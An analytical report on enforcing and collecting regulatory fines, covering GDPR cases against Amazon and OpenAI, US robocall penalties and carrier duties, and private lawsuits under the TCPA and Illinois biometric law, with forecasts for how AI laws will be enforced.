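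Paperjam's *€746m fine CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026) gives two reasons why the decision was overturned. The CNPD had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. The EU Court of Justice made intent or negligence a condition for any GDPR fine in December 2023, when it ruled on two other cases. The CNPD had also imposed a fine almost automatically after finding the breaches, without considering whether another measure would have been more appropriate.

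The first mistake was partly bad luck, because the EU rulings came more than two years after the fine. The second is harder to excuse, because GDPR has always listed other measures authorities can take.

Both sides presented the judgment as a success. According to CNPD (2026), the court endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety", while Amazon told Paperjam that the court had "recognised our position". The CNPD's description is accurate for the breaches. Before the final hearing, Amazon had also switched to asking users for consent, as the authority had ordered. However, Amazon owed no fine almost eight years after the original complaint.

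A new fine is still possible. In August 2026 the CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, said the authority was working on a new decision with its EU counterparts, but it was too early to give a date or an outcome, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). The test for negligence is not very demanding. Under the 2023 rulings, a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it didn't know it was breaching GDPR. Amazon says it acted in good faith under an ambiguous new law with no clear guidance.

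AI companies will probably make the same argument. The AI Act states that the Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, so the AI Office knows from the start that it must prove intent or negligence. The Office's published guidance and early talks with companies should help, because a provider that ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim that it didn't understand the rule.

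### Other reasons courts cancel or reduce fines

Companies challenge GDPR decisions most often on procedural grounds, according to the European Commission. How often they go to court differs greatly between countries. In Romania they challenged all 26 decisions that found a breach, while in the Netherlands they challenged 23% of such decisions. Belgium had the highest success rate for challenges, at 39%.

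Companies can no longer overturn a fine on the ground that the authority didn't attribute the breach to a specific person. In 2020 an €18 million fine against the Austrian postal service failed on this ground, as did the betting café's. EU rulings in December 2023 then established that an authority doesn't need to identify a responsible individual before it fines a company. Those rulings saved some fines, but they also led to Luxembourg losing its largest.

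Courts also reduce fines they find disproportionate. In 2019 Germany's federal authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because callers could obtain a customer's data by giving a name and date of birth. A court in Bonn cut the fine to €900,000 the following year because it considered the breach minor and thought the authority had relied too heavily on the company's turnover. Companies can also win on jurisdiction, as OpenAI did when a court in Rome annulled its €15 million fine in 2026.

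The advisory firm Alliance Risk calculated that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, almost 40% of the fines announced since 2018 by value (€2.8 billion of €7.1 billion), according to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026). This estimate looks too low, because the Amazon fine, Meta's record fine and Uber's €290 million fine account for €2.2 billion of the €2.8 billion. That leaves only about €0.6 billion for every other case, including all the other Irish appeals.

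### Fines that nobody has paid yet

Ireland imposed €4.04 billion in fines over six years but had collected only €20 million, or about 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Of the amount collected, €17 million came from fines imposed in 2022, according to yearly figures in RTÉ (2026).

Most of this money is delayed and may still be paid. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the Data Protection Commission can't collect it while an appeal is pending. Most of the cases with unpaid fines were under appeal. The companies can generally afford to pay, unlike many of the robocallers who owe penalties in the United States.

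AI Office fines should be easier to collect, because challenging a Commission fine in the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend it. Companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee until the case ends. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase an AI Act fine, so they don't have to send the whole case back to the regulator to correct a miscalculation.

### The expected penalty

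The chance of a fine, its size and its survival can be combined into one number:

expected penalty = chance of a fine × amount × share upheld and paid

We can estimate the chance of a fine for the provider with €20 billion in turnover from the 60% forecast that the AI Office will fine some model provider by the end of 2028. If there is a one-in-five chance that the fined provider is this company, its risk is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.

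The amount has to be an average of the possible fines, weighted by their probabilities, because even a small chance of a very large fine raises it a lot. A two-thirds chance of about €7 million and a one-third chance of about €160 million give an average of €58 million.

For the share upheld and paid, assume that the company appeals and succeeds 39% of the time, as in Belgium. If half of the successful appeals cancel the fine and the other half cut it by 50%, the company still pays about 71% on average. The expected penalty is then:

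0.12 × €58 million × 0.71 ≈ €5 million

This estimate is less than 1% of the €600 million cap and roughly equal to two hours of the company's revenue. Over 90% of it comes from the one-in-three chance of a large fine. It is probably a little too high, because the formula assumes that large and small fines are equally likely to survive appeal, while companies fight large ones harder. Using Ireland's payment rate of 0.5% instead would reduce the result to about €35,000, but that would treat every pending appeal as if the company had already won.

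A provider that could save €20 million by skipping a required safety evaluation would therefore still gain financially if fines were its only concern. But the AI Office can also restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw it from the EU market, which could cost a company of this size far more than €5 million.

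## Robocalls: unpaid penalties and the turn to phone companies

Large GDPR fines often go unpaid because the companies are still appealing. US robocall fines go unpaid mainly because many of the callers have no money or can't be found, and because the agency that imposes the fines can't collect them.

The best-known figures come from records the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2019. Since 2015 the FCC had ordered robocallers and other telemarketing offenders to pay $208.4 million, and the government had collected $6,790, or about 0.003%, according to Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*. The FTC did better, collecting $121 million, or 8%, of the $1.5 billion in court judgments since 2004, according to LevittownNow's *FCC, FTC Fined Robocallers More Than $1.5 Billion Since 2004* (2019). Its cases included established companies such as DirecTV, which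 could afford to pay.

The FCC's record has not improved since. Its 2023 report to Congress, quoted by the trade site Commsrisk, says the Justice Department collected nothing in the robocall cases the FCC had referred to it in 2022 or the first 11 months of 2023. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) reports that the government collected nothing in 2024 either. Meanwhile, the fines grew, and the largest, about $300 million, came in 2023 (KSL's *FCC issues historic $300M fine against the largest robocall scam*). The FCC's chair ​told Congress in a letter that robocall fines had exceeded $500 million in a single year.

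The FTC has collected nearly $400 million from violators since the Do Not Call Registry began, according to Orrick (2026). This figure may not cover the same things as the earlier $121 million, so the increase is a poor measure of progress.

### Why robocalling is cheap and hard to trace

Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute. The FCC says wholesale rates for calls from almost anywhere in the world to US mobile phones are now below one cent a minute. Internet phone companies also began billing in six-second steps instead of rounding up to the minute. At one cent a minute, a six-second call costs a tenth of a cent, so a billion such calls cost about $1 million.

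Callers can also fake ("spoof") the number shown on the recipient's screen, and they often choose a local one. A call may pass through several phone companies, some of them tiny firms with rented servers and an online sign-up page. Many illegal robocalls, possibly most, start overseas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

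### What happened to one $225 million fine

In March 2021 the FCC fined two Texas telemarketers, John Spiller and Jakob Mears, and their companies $225 million. They had made about a billion calls, many of them spoofed, to sell short-term health insurance, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of John C. Spiller; Jakob A. Mears* (2021). The fine came to 22.5 cents per call, more than 200 times what a six-second call costs at today's rates.

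The men asked the FCC to reconsider. It refused in June 2023, more than two years after the original order (In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Upholds $225 Million Fine for Robocallers*), and passed the unpaid fine to the Justice Department on 15 June. The government collected none of it between January and November 2023, or in 2024. The department must sue within five years of an order, so its deadline passed in March 2026 unless the request for reconsideration extended it.

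Eight states, including Texas, had meanwhile sued the same men and won a judgment of nearly $245 million in March 2023 (Law360's *State Of Texas et al v. Rising Eagle Capital Group LLC*). The judgment also banned Spiller from telemarketing, but he kept telemarketing through aliases and new phone companies, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Wins Judgment Forcing Robocaller Out of Telecommunications Business* (2025). A judge found him in contempt of court and later ordered him to pay $601,763 towards the states' legal costs (Communications Daily's *Federal Judge* (2025)). The new order also bars him from starting any more phone companies, which may matter more than the $470 million in nominal penalties.

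### Who has to collect

The FCC can't sue for an unpaid fine. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to go to court. The department pursued two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Often it can't find the people who owe the money, or it has more important cases. An FCC spokesman quoted in Harton (2019) said many of the targets are individuals and small operations.

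The government doesn't always collect the penalties it wins through judgments or settlements. In January 2024 a phone company accused of helping to send billions of illegal robocalls settled for a $10 million penalty, but the payment was suspended because the company couldn't afford it. The Congressional Research Service also says the department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man that year, but that was the amount of a court judgment, and the FCC's figures show that none of it was collected.

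A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have let the FCC sue if the Justice Department did not do so within a set time. This would have helped with cases the department neglects, but the FCC's lawyers would still have faced defendants who were broke or missing.

### The Supreme Court makes the fines optional

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, could not impose penalties for fraud through internal proceedings, because defendants had a right to a jury. The FCC also fines companies without a jury. Earlier that year, it had fined T-Mobile $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid, then used *Jarkesy* to challenge the fines. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine, and two others upheld the rest.

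On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, but its reasoning weakened the agency's fines. The Court held that the fines don't violate the right to a jury because they don't by themselves require anyone to pay. A company owes money only if the Justice Department sues and wins, and the jury in that case decides the facts anew, regardless of what the FCC found. Until then, the fine earns no interest and the FCC can't use it against the company in other proceedings.

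A legal commentator at Reason (2026) predicted that "carriers will simply decline to pay and wait to be sued". Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) likewise expects the Justice Department's choices to matter more, especially in large disputed cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) is less certain that carriers will refuse to pay, because a trial is expensive and a company may not want to defy its main regulator. Both views are plausible for different cases, since a carrier has good reason to refuse to pay a $57 million penalty but probably not a $100,000 one.

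AT&T wants its $57 million back, arguing that the FCC's order misled it into paying too soon. The FCC opposed a refund in September 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*). Together, the fined companies want about $200 million returned.

The ruling has little effect on the state AI laws, since attorneys general go to court for penalties anyway. It matters more for any federal AI regulator Congress might create. At least eleven other federal laws use a procedure like the FCC's, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could copy that procedure. But a fine imposed this way would be much weaker than one from the EU's AI Office, because a company normally has to pay or guarantee an AI Office fine while it appeals.

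### Making phone companies responsible

Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019. The Act let the FCC fine robocallers without warning them first and gave the agency four years, instead of one, to act on intentional violations. Its more important provisions concern the phone companies that carry the calls, which now have three main duties.

- **Signing calls.** The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature. The highest level means that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number shown. A middle level means that it knows only the customer, and the lowest covers unverified calls, such as those arriving from another network. The company that delivers the call uses this information to decide whether to connect it, label it as likely spam or block it.
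- **Tracing calls.** An industry group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call where the call came from, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each step. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer within 24 hours.
- **Registering.** Since 2021, phone companies have had to describe their efforts against robocalls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other companies must refuse calls that come directly from one that isn't listed.

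Removing a phone company from the database can therefore end its US business without a jury trial, Justice Department involvement or payment of a penalty. Other phone companies enforce the removal and must stop taking the company's calls within two days.

The FCC was slow to use this power on a large scale. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to fix their entries or explain why it shouldn't remove them. Commsrisk's *Recap* later mocked this as a purge "that never happened". But in August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies that had all appeared in traces of suspicious calls, and then more than 1,200 others. On 13 November 2026 it removed eight more for ignoring trace requests, bringing the total since January 2025 to over 1,400 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Nearly all the removals therefore happened in one month, and many were probably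 for bad paperwork, not proven illegal calls.

New companies also keep replacing the old ones. Traces in 2024 turned up 275 phone companies that the industry group hadn't seen before. The FCC (2025) says robocallers have used the growing number of internet phone companies with direct access to phone numbers to get around signing and tracing. In November 2026, it voted to deny several Chinese telecom firms that access (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The same month, 49 attorneys general suggested ways to strengthen the robocall database (Law360, *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*).

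A bill before the Senate, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would require phone companies to post a $100,000 bond before they could carry calls. The bond would partly solve the collection problem, because the money would be available before anyone broke the rules. It could also drive out honest small companies.

The FCC still fines phone companies. In 2026 it proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam, which had accepted calls from an unregistered foreign company. According to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider*, the FCC started from $2,500 per call, or $5,625,000 in total, and took off 20% because Voxbeam blocked the traffic within a day of the first trace request. That comes to $2,000 for each of 2,250 calls, compared with 22.5 cents per call for Spiller and Mears. A company that wants to stay in business is also much more likely to pay.

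### Fewer faked numbers, more text messages

The number of complaints to the FCC has fallen since 2021, but not evenly.

| Subject of complaint | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading caller ID | 57,075 | 29,180 | −49% |
| Robocalls and junk faxes | 46,189 | 33,137 | −28% |
| Sales calls to Do Not Call numbers | 97,677 | 73,028 | −25% |

Large phone companies had to start signing calls by June 2021. Signing addresses caller ID problems, and complaints about those have fallen the most. If people had just grown tired of complaining, all three rows should have fallen by similar amounts. Although 2021 was a peak year, caller ID complaints also fell the most when measured from 2020, by 46%. This is reasonable evidence that signing reduced spoofing, though one complaint can count in more than one row.

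It's less clear whether people get fewer robocalls. Americans received 4.2 billion in April 2026, or about 13 each, including legal ones such as appointment reminders. The Congressional Research Service cites an 11% fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume calls from 2021 to 2022, but says the overall effect of signing is hard to isolate. It also cites a December 2025 report in which the consumer group US PIRG says, in the title, that robocalls had reached a six-year high.

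Signing has large gaps. Only about 45% of calls carry the highest level of signature, partly because the system doesn't work on older, non-internet networks. A signature also contains no information about what the caller will say.

Some callers seem to have switched to text messages. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to figures from the call-blocking company Robokiller that the Congressional Research Service cites. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a yearly average against a month of heavy holiday marketing, and texts might have grown even without new rules for calls. But the timing is consistent with a switch, and texts are less regulated. They have no equivalent of call signing or the database, and apps such as WhatsApp aren't even covered by the rules that make carriers block texts from certain numbers.

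### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls and paid someone $150 to make the recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a local political figure who was not involved.

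In February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Robocalls that use them therefore generally need the recipient's consent, and people who receive illegal ones can sue. In May the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer, which it confirmed in September. But the fine was for false caller ID, under a 2009 law, so the FCC could have brought much the same case if an impressionist had recorded the message.

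The FCC also pursued Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the phone network. Lingo had given the calls the highest level of signature even though the number belonged to someone else. The FCC sent the company a warning on 6 February and proposed a $2 million fine in May. On 21 August, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully.

Lingo, the phone company, settled about seven months after the calls, while Kramer's fine went to the Justice Department in December. Lingo knew less about the message than Kramer did, but it was easier to find and had a business to protect.

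### Forecast for small, foreign and anonymous AI offenders

Many people who break AI rules will be more like Spiller or Kramer than like Google. They will include anonymous operators of "nudification" sites, overseas scammers who clone voices, and small firms that close when a regulator writes to them. Enforcers will probably announce some very large penalties against them. They will probably collect less than 10% of that money within three years of imposing the penalties. The FTC's 8% collection rate includes payments from large companies, so it is a generous benchmark for these offenders. Clearview AI's unpaid European fines suggest that even a well-known company may be able to avoid paying just by being abroad.

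Texas can take offenders to court under its AI law without help from the Justice Department, so it avoids the FCC's main obstacle. It still can't collect money that defendants don't have. Texas should collect most of what established companies agree to pay, but very little from anyone like Spiller.

Regulators will therefore have good reason to turn to intermediaries, as the FCC did.

| Intermediary | What it can cut off | How an offender could avoid it |
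|---|---|---|
| App store | Access to phone users | Use a website |
| Web host | The website | Move to a host abroad |
| Payment firm | Income from customers | Take cryptocurrency or sell advertising |
| AI model provider | The account that generates the content | Download a model |
| Phone company or messaging app | Delivery to victims | Switch to another channel |

App stores and payment firms look like the most likely early targets. Only a few of them are important, they have plenty of money, and they already remove apps or merchants that break their rules. There is perhaps a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 a US or EU enforcer will take formal action against an app store, host or payment firm over somebody else's illegal AI tool. Enforcers should start putting informal pressure on these companies much sooner.

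This approach will probably work less well for AI than it did for phone calls. Every call to a US phone has to pass through a phone company, and the FCC can order other phone companies to stop dealing with a bad one. US law has no register of web hosts or model providers like the one for phone companies. Text messaging may be a better comparison, because much of the checking is voluntary and offenders can move to services that the rules don't cover.

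The parallel is weakest for AI models that people can download. A model provider can close a user's account, but it can't see or stop what someone does with a copy on their own computer. Offenders may still need help to reach their victims. Kramer, for example, would have needed a phone company whether his fake voice came from an online service or a downloaded model.

Even phone companies have little control over a scammer who clones one person's voice and calls a single relative. The Congressional Research Service thinks such a call wouldn't legally be a robocall unless the scammer used automatic dialling equipment. That seems too narrow, since the FCC describes the law as covering artificial voices as well as automatic dialling. Either way, a single call doesn't create the pattern of suspicious traffic that usually prompts a trace, so the phone company may never learn that anything was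 wrong.

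## Private lawsuits and campaign groups

People who receive illegal robocalls can sue the caller under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Their lawyers file thousands of cases a year, mostly against companies that can pay.

A right to sue is worth little when the harm is small. An unwanted call wastes perhaps a minute, and no court would award enough for that minute to cover a lawyer's fees. Statutory damages address this by setting a fixed sum for each violation. Lawyers working for a share of the proceeds then choose the targets, instead of officials with a limited budget, and they can keep filing as long as the cases bring in more than they cost.

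### $500 a call

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* sets out the Act's two private rights of action. People who receive automated or prerecorded calls without their consent can claim a fixed $500, or their actual loss if that is greater. People who receive sales calls that break the do-not-call rules can sue only if they received more than one from the same company within 12 months. They can then be awarded "up to" $500, and the company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. In both cases, the judge may triple the award if the breach was wilful.

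A company that makes 100,000 illegal automated calls owes $500 per call, or $50 million in total, and up to $150 million if it acted wilfully. If it settles for 5% of the $50 million and the lawyers take a third, the lawyers earn about $830,000 and the recipients get about $17 per call.

Class actions are the norm under the Act because it doesn't make a losing company pay the winner's legal fees, according to TCPAWorld's *NUMBERS DON’T LIE* (2025), a post on a blog for companies facing these suits. A lawyer acting for one person who received two calls would earn only a share of $1,000. The post counts 1,807 class actions in 2025, against 174 under the federal debt-collection law and 91 under the credit-reporting law. According to the National Law Review, the 1,807 covers only January to October and was nearly double the 915 of a year earlier.

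Plaintiffs filed 1,641 TCPA cases in 2024 and 2,628 in 2025, counting both individual suits and class actions, according to CompliancePoint's *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026). Class actions reached a monthly record of 255 in April 2026 (TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026)). They then dropped to 108 in July, 45% below July 2025, though the year-to-date total was still up about 10% (TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026)). Filings fell again in September, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, so the boom may have peaked.

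Financial companies were the defendants in 39% of the 2025 cases, and retailers in 17%. These companies call and text a lot of people, use their real names, keep records that can prove the case, and have money. At $500 a call, Spiller and Mears, the Texas telemarketers, would owe about $500 billion, but a lawyer working for a share of what they actually pay would earn almost nothing.

The largest settlements have therefore come from well-known companies, leaving public agencies to pursue offenders who have no money, are abroad or can't be identified. Capital One paid $75 million and HSBC $40 million, according to Manatt's *Surprising Results for U.S. Chamber Statistics on TCPA Cases*. Either sum is thousands of times what the government collected from FCC robocall fines between 2015 and 2019.

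### Judges decide what the Act means

When private parties enforce a law, the regulator also loses some control over how the law is interpreted. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a chiropractic practice brought a class action over unsolicited faxes under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC then ruled that the Act didn't cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court thought it had to follow the FCC, which reduced the case to 12 faxes and $6,000, according to Nelson Mullins (2025). On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that trial courts must interpret the Act for themselves and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*).

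The next important decision helped defendants. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that text messages are not "telephone calls" under the private right of action for do-not-call violations, although the FCC treats them as calls. Congress wrote the provision in 1991, a year before the first text message was sent. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* notes that other appeals courts may disagree and that people can still sue over texts under other provisions. Because the ruling came in mid-July, it can explain only part of that month's drop in filings.

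The FCC's 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" has the same weakness. A judge in a private suit doesn't have to accept it. Most judges probably will, because a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but companies can no longer rely on the regulator's guidance to protect them from lawsuits.

### Illinois: eleven quiet years, then a flood

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of a person's face or hand. Individuals can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees.

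Hardly anyone used the law until 2015, when users sued Facebook and other photo services over face recognition. Workers then began suing employers who made them clock in with a fingerprint. Many more lawsuits followed after January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs needn't show any harm beyond the violation itself. That case concerned a 14-year-old's thumbprint at a Six Flags amusement park. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million and TikTok for $92 million.

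In 2023 the same court decided that every scan was a separate violation. If 100 employees each scan a finger twice a day for 250 days a year, that makes 50,000 violations, or $50 million at the lower rate. White Castle, the burger chain that lost the case, had estimated its own exposure at up to $17 billion. It had warned of "annihilative liability", a phrase quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

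The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting damages to one recovery per person. The firm in the example would now owe $100,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

The number of suits in the first years was a very poor guide to what followed. If few people sue at first under an AI law with a private right of action, the reason may only be that no court has yet settled what a plaintiff has to prove.

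### The European route

GDPR has no statutory damages. People can claim compensation, but the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that each claimant has to show some damage, however slight. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook. At that rate, 100,000 people would get €10 million in total, a fifth of the minimum for 100,000 American robocalls.

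Article 80 of GDPR lets a person authorise a nonprofit, such as a campaign group, to complain to an authority or go to court on their behalf. Member states may also let such groups act without anyone's authorisation.

noyb has made more of this than any other group. It looks for practices that many companies share and that it can document from a screen, and it files similar complaints in several countries. In 2021 it used software to check websites' cookie banners and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, with instructions for fixing the problem. The companies corrected 42% of the violations within a month, and noyb filed 422 formal complaints against those that had not fully complied. It also sues authorities that don't act. Its case over Meta's data transfers took three rounds of litigation against the Irish authority, at an estimated cost of more than €10 million, according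 to noyb.

noyb traces €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 to its own litigation, or almost 40%. But two Meta cases account for nearly €1.6 billion of that. Without them, its share of the remaining fines is under 4%. By 2023 authorities had made a legal finding in only 3.9% of its 800 or so cases, while about 6% had ended in a settlement or withdrawal. These are the results of a group that files widely and occasionally wins something enormous. The fines go to the state, so noyb, unlike an American class-action lawyer, has no financial reason to prefer cases that settle quickly.

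Since June 2023, an EU directive on representative actions has also required every member state to let approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once, to stop a practice or obtain compensation. noyb gained approval in late 2024. These suits will probably remain rarer than American class actions, because the loser usually pays both sides' legal costs and many countries require consumers to sign up before they can receive compensation.

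### Private suits under AI laws

The AI Act does not give individuals their own right to claim damages. However, consumer organisations have been able to enforce it under the representative actions directive since 2 August 2026. They can bring actions over a chatbot that fails to identify itself to customers, but probably not over software that rejects job applicants, because the directive protects people only as consumers.

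| Law | Who can sue privately | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Approved consumer organisations | An order to stop; compensation if other law provides it |
| GDPR, applied to AI | Individuals, or nonprofits for them | Compensation for proven damage |
| California, companion chatbots | People injured by a violation | $1,000 per violation or actual loss, plus legal fees |
| Illinois, biometric data | People whose data a company collected unlawfully | $1,000 or $5,000 each, plus legal fees |
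| Illinois, AI in employment | Workers and applicants, after going to a state agency | Actual losses |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act, AI voices | People who receive the calls | $500 to $1,500 per call |
| California, automated decisions | Nobody | Privacy agency and attorney general only |
| Colorado; Texas; California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Attorney general only |

California's companion-chatbot law is the closest of the new AI statutes to the telephone act. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Plaintiffs must have suffered an actual injury, which should keep out some of the purely technical claims that are common under robocall law. But the operator has to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, so a lawyer can afford to take a serious case without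 assembling a class.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more than the AI Act to people injured by an AI system. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Breaches of the AI Act could therefore help people win compensation, which the Act itself does not offer.

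### Deterrence or income for lawyers

Business groups say private suits punish the wrong companies. In *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, Waguespack (2025) testified for the US Chamber of Commerce that plaintiffs have "little incentive" to pursue overseas scammers and instead sue over honest mistakes. One company faced a claim of more than $4 million after a technical fault caused 8,645 wrong calls. Albuquerque was sued for texting residents about town hall meetings during the pandemic and had to defend itself through an appeal. In another case, 1,237,296 people were to share a $35 million fund, about $28 each before legal fees.

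The filing data support part of this complaint. People who sued at least twice in 2025 brought 54% of that year's cases, and one lawyer handled a fifth of the national total. The five busiest law firms brought about 38% of the cases. CompliancePoint, which sells compliance services to telemarketers, puts that share at 45%, but it counts everyone who sued without a lawyer as one firm.

EPIC (2017), a privacy group, conceded that class settlements often bring consumers little money, but argued that telephone cases typically make companies change their practices. Private suits also continue when governments cut back enforcement. In *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, Winters (2025) told the same hearing on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that the Justice Department had eliminated its Consumer Protection Branch that April.

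Evidence that private lawsuits change companies' behaviour is stronger for Illinois's biometric privacy law than for telemarketing law. Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in 2021, the year a judge approved its settlement, though it cited wider public concerns. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI under the Illinois law, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies across the United States. European authorities fined Clearview without comparable success.

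Eighty companies were sued over telemarketing in all three years from 2023 to 2025. We can't tell from these counts whether they kept breaking the law or lawyers kept suing them because they pay. Overall, private suits seem to deter established companies from clear violations, sometimes at a cost out of proportion to the harm, but seem to have almost no effect on fraudsters.

### Where lawsuits will come first

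Private plaintiffs will probably sue before regulators act where an AI law offers fixed damages and a well-known company has treated many people the same way. Companion chatbots in California fit best. There is perhaps a 75% chance that an operator will pay a publicly reported settlement or judgment under the state's companion-chatbot law by the end of 2028. Illinois is the most likely place for suits over AI note-taking tools that recognise speakers by their voices. Companies that use AI agents for sales calls will be exposed to suits under the telephone act nationwide.

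There is about a 70% chance that someone in Europe will file a private lawsuit based on the AI Act before the AI Office issues its first fine. Consumer organisations are likely claimants, but a competing business might sue first. German law lets competitors sue over breaches of rules on market conduct, usually after sending a warning letter that demands legal costs. If German courts treat the AI Act's labelling duties as such rules, a shop with an unlabelled chatbot may receive a warning letter from a competitor's lawyer before any regulator notices the breach.

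Regulators will have to bring the first cases over the safety duties of the largest AI developers, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't allow private suits. Unless an attorney general acts, a missing safety plan or an unreported incident will probably reach a court only after a model has injured someone who can sue under ordinary injury law.

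## AI cases already brought under privacy and consumer law

Public enforcers started acting against AI companies years before any AI statute applied. European data protection authorities used GDPR, while the FTC and state attorneys general used general bans on unfair and deceptive practices. In practice, GDPR was the EU's first working enforcement law for AI, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026).

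Regulators at first had no other law to use, but a Texas case suggests that they may prefer older laws even when they have a choice. The state's AI law has been in force since January 2026 and bans building AI to encourage self-harm. When Texas sued OpenAI in October over suicides and other harms, it asked for $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). That matches the maximum under the state's general consumer law, although the AI law's maximum penalties are higher. But the AI law requires Texas to prove that the developer intended the harm, and it gives companies time to fix a curable breach. Under the consumer law, Texas only has to show that OpenAI misled people.

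### Italy's quick bans and slow fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. Press reports and the authority's own tests had shown that the app could give children unsuitable replies and asked new users only for a name, email address and gender. The Garante fined Luka €5 million 26 months later, in April 2025, partly because the company claimed to exclude minors but had no adequate way of checking ages.

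The ChatGPT case began similarly, when a fault on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from using Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without a valid legal basis, informing users poorly, failing to report the leak and not checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign.

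A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* explains the reasoning. OpenAI had no European base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised that company as OpenAI's main establishment. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and kept the case. But under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made, and the Garante made its final decision almost nine months after the Irish authority's recognition.

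The Garante argued that the one-stop shop covered only continuing breaches, and that OpenAI's breaches had ended before its Irish company existed. The court answered that, on that reading, judges would have to examine the breach before they knew which authority could investigate it. That seems procedurally right, though the ruling lets a company change its regulator halfway through a case. France had narrowly avoided the same problem in the Google case.

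Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record as "one fine, zero survivors". It was written before the court published its reasons, and it wrongly said the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. But its larger point still holds, because no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

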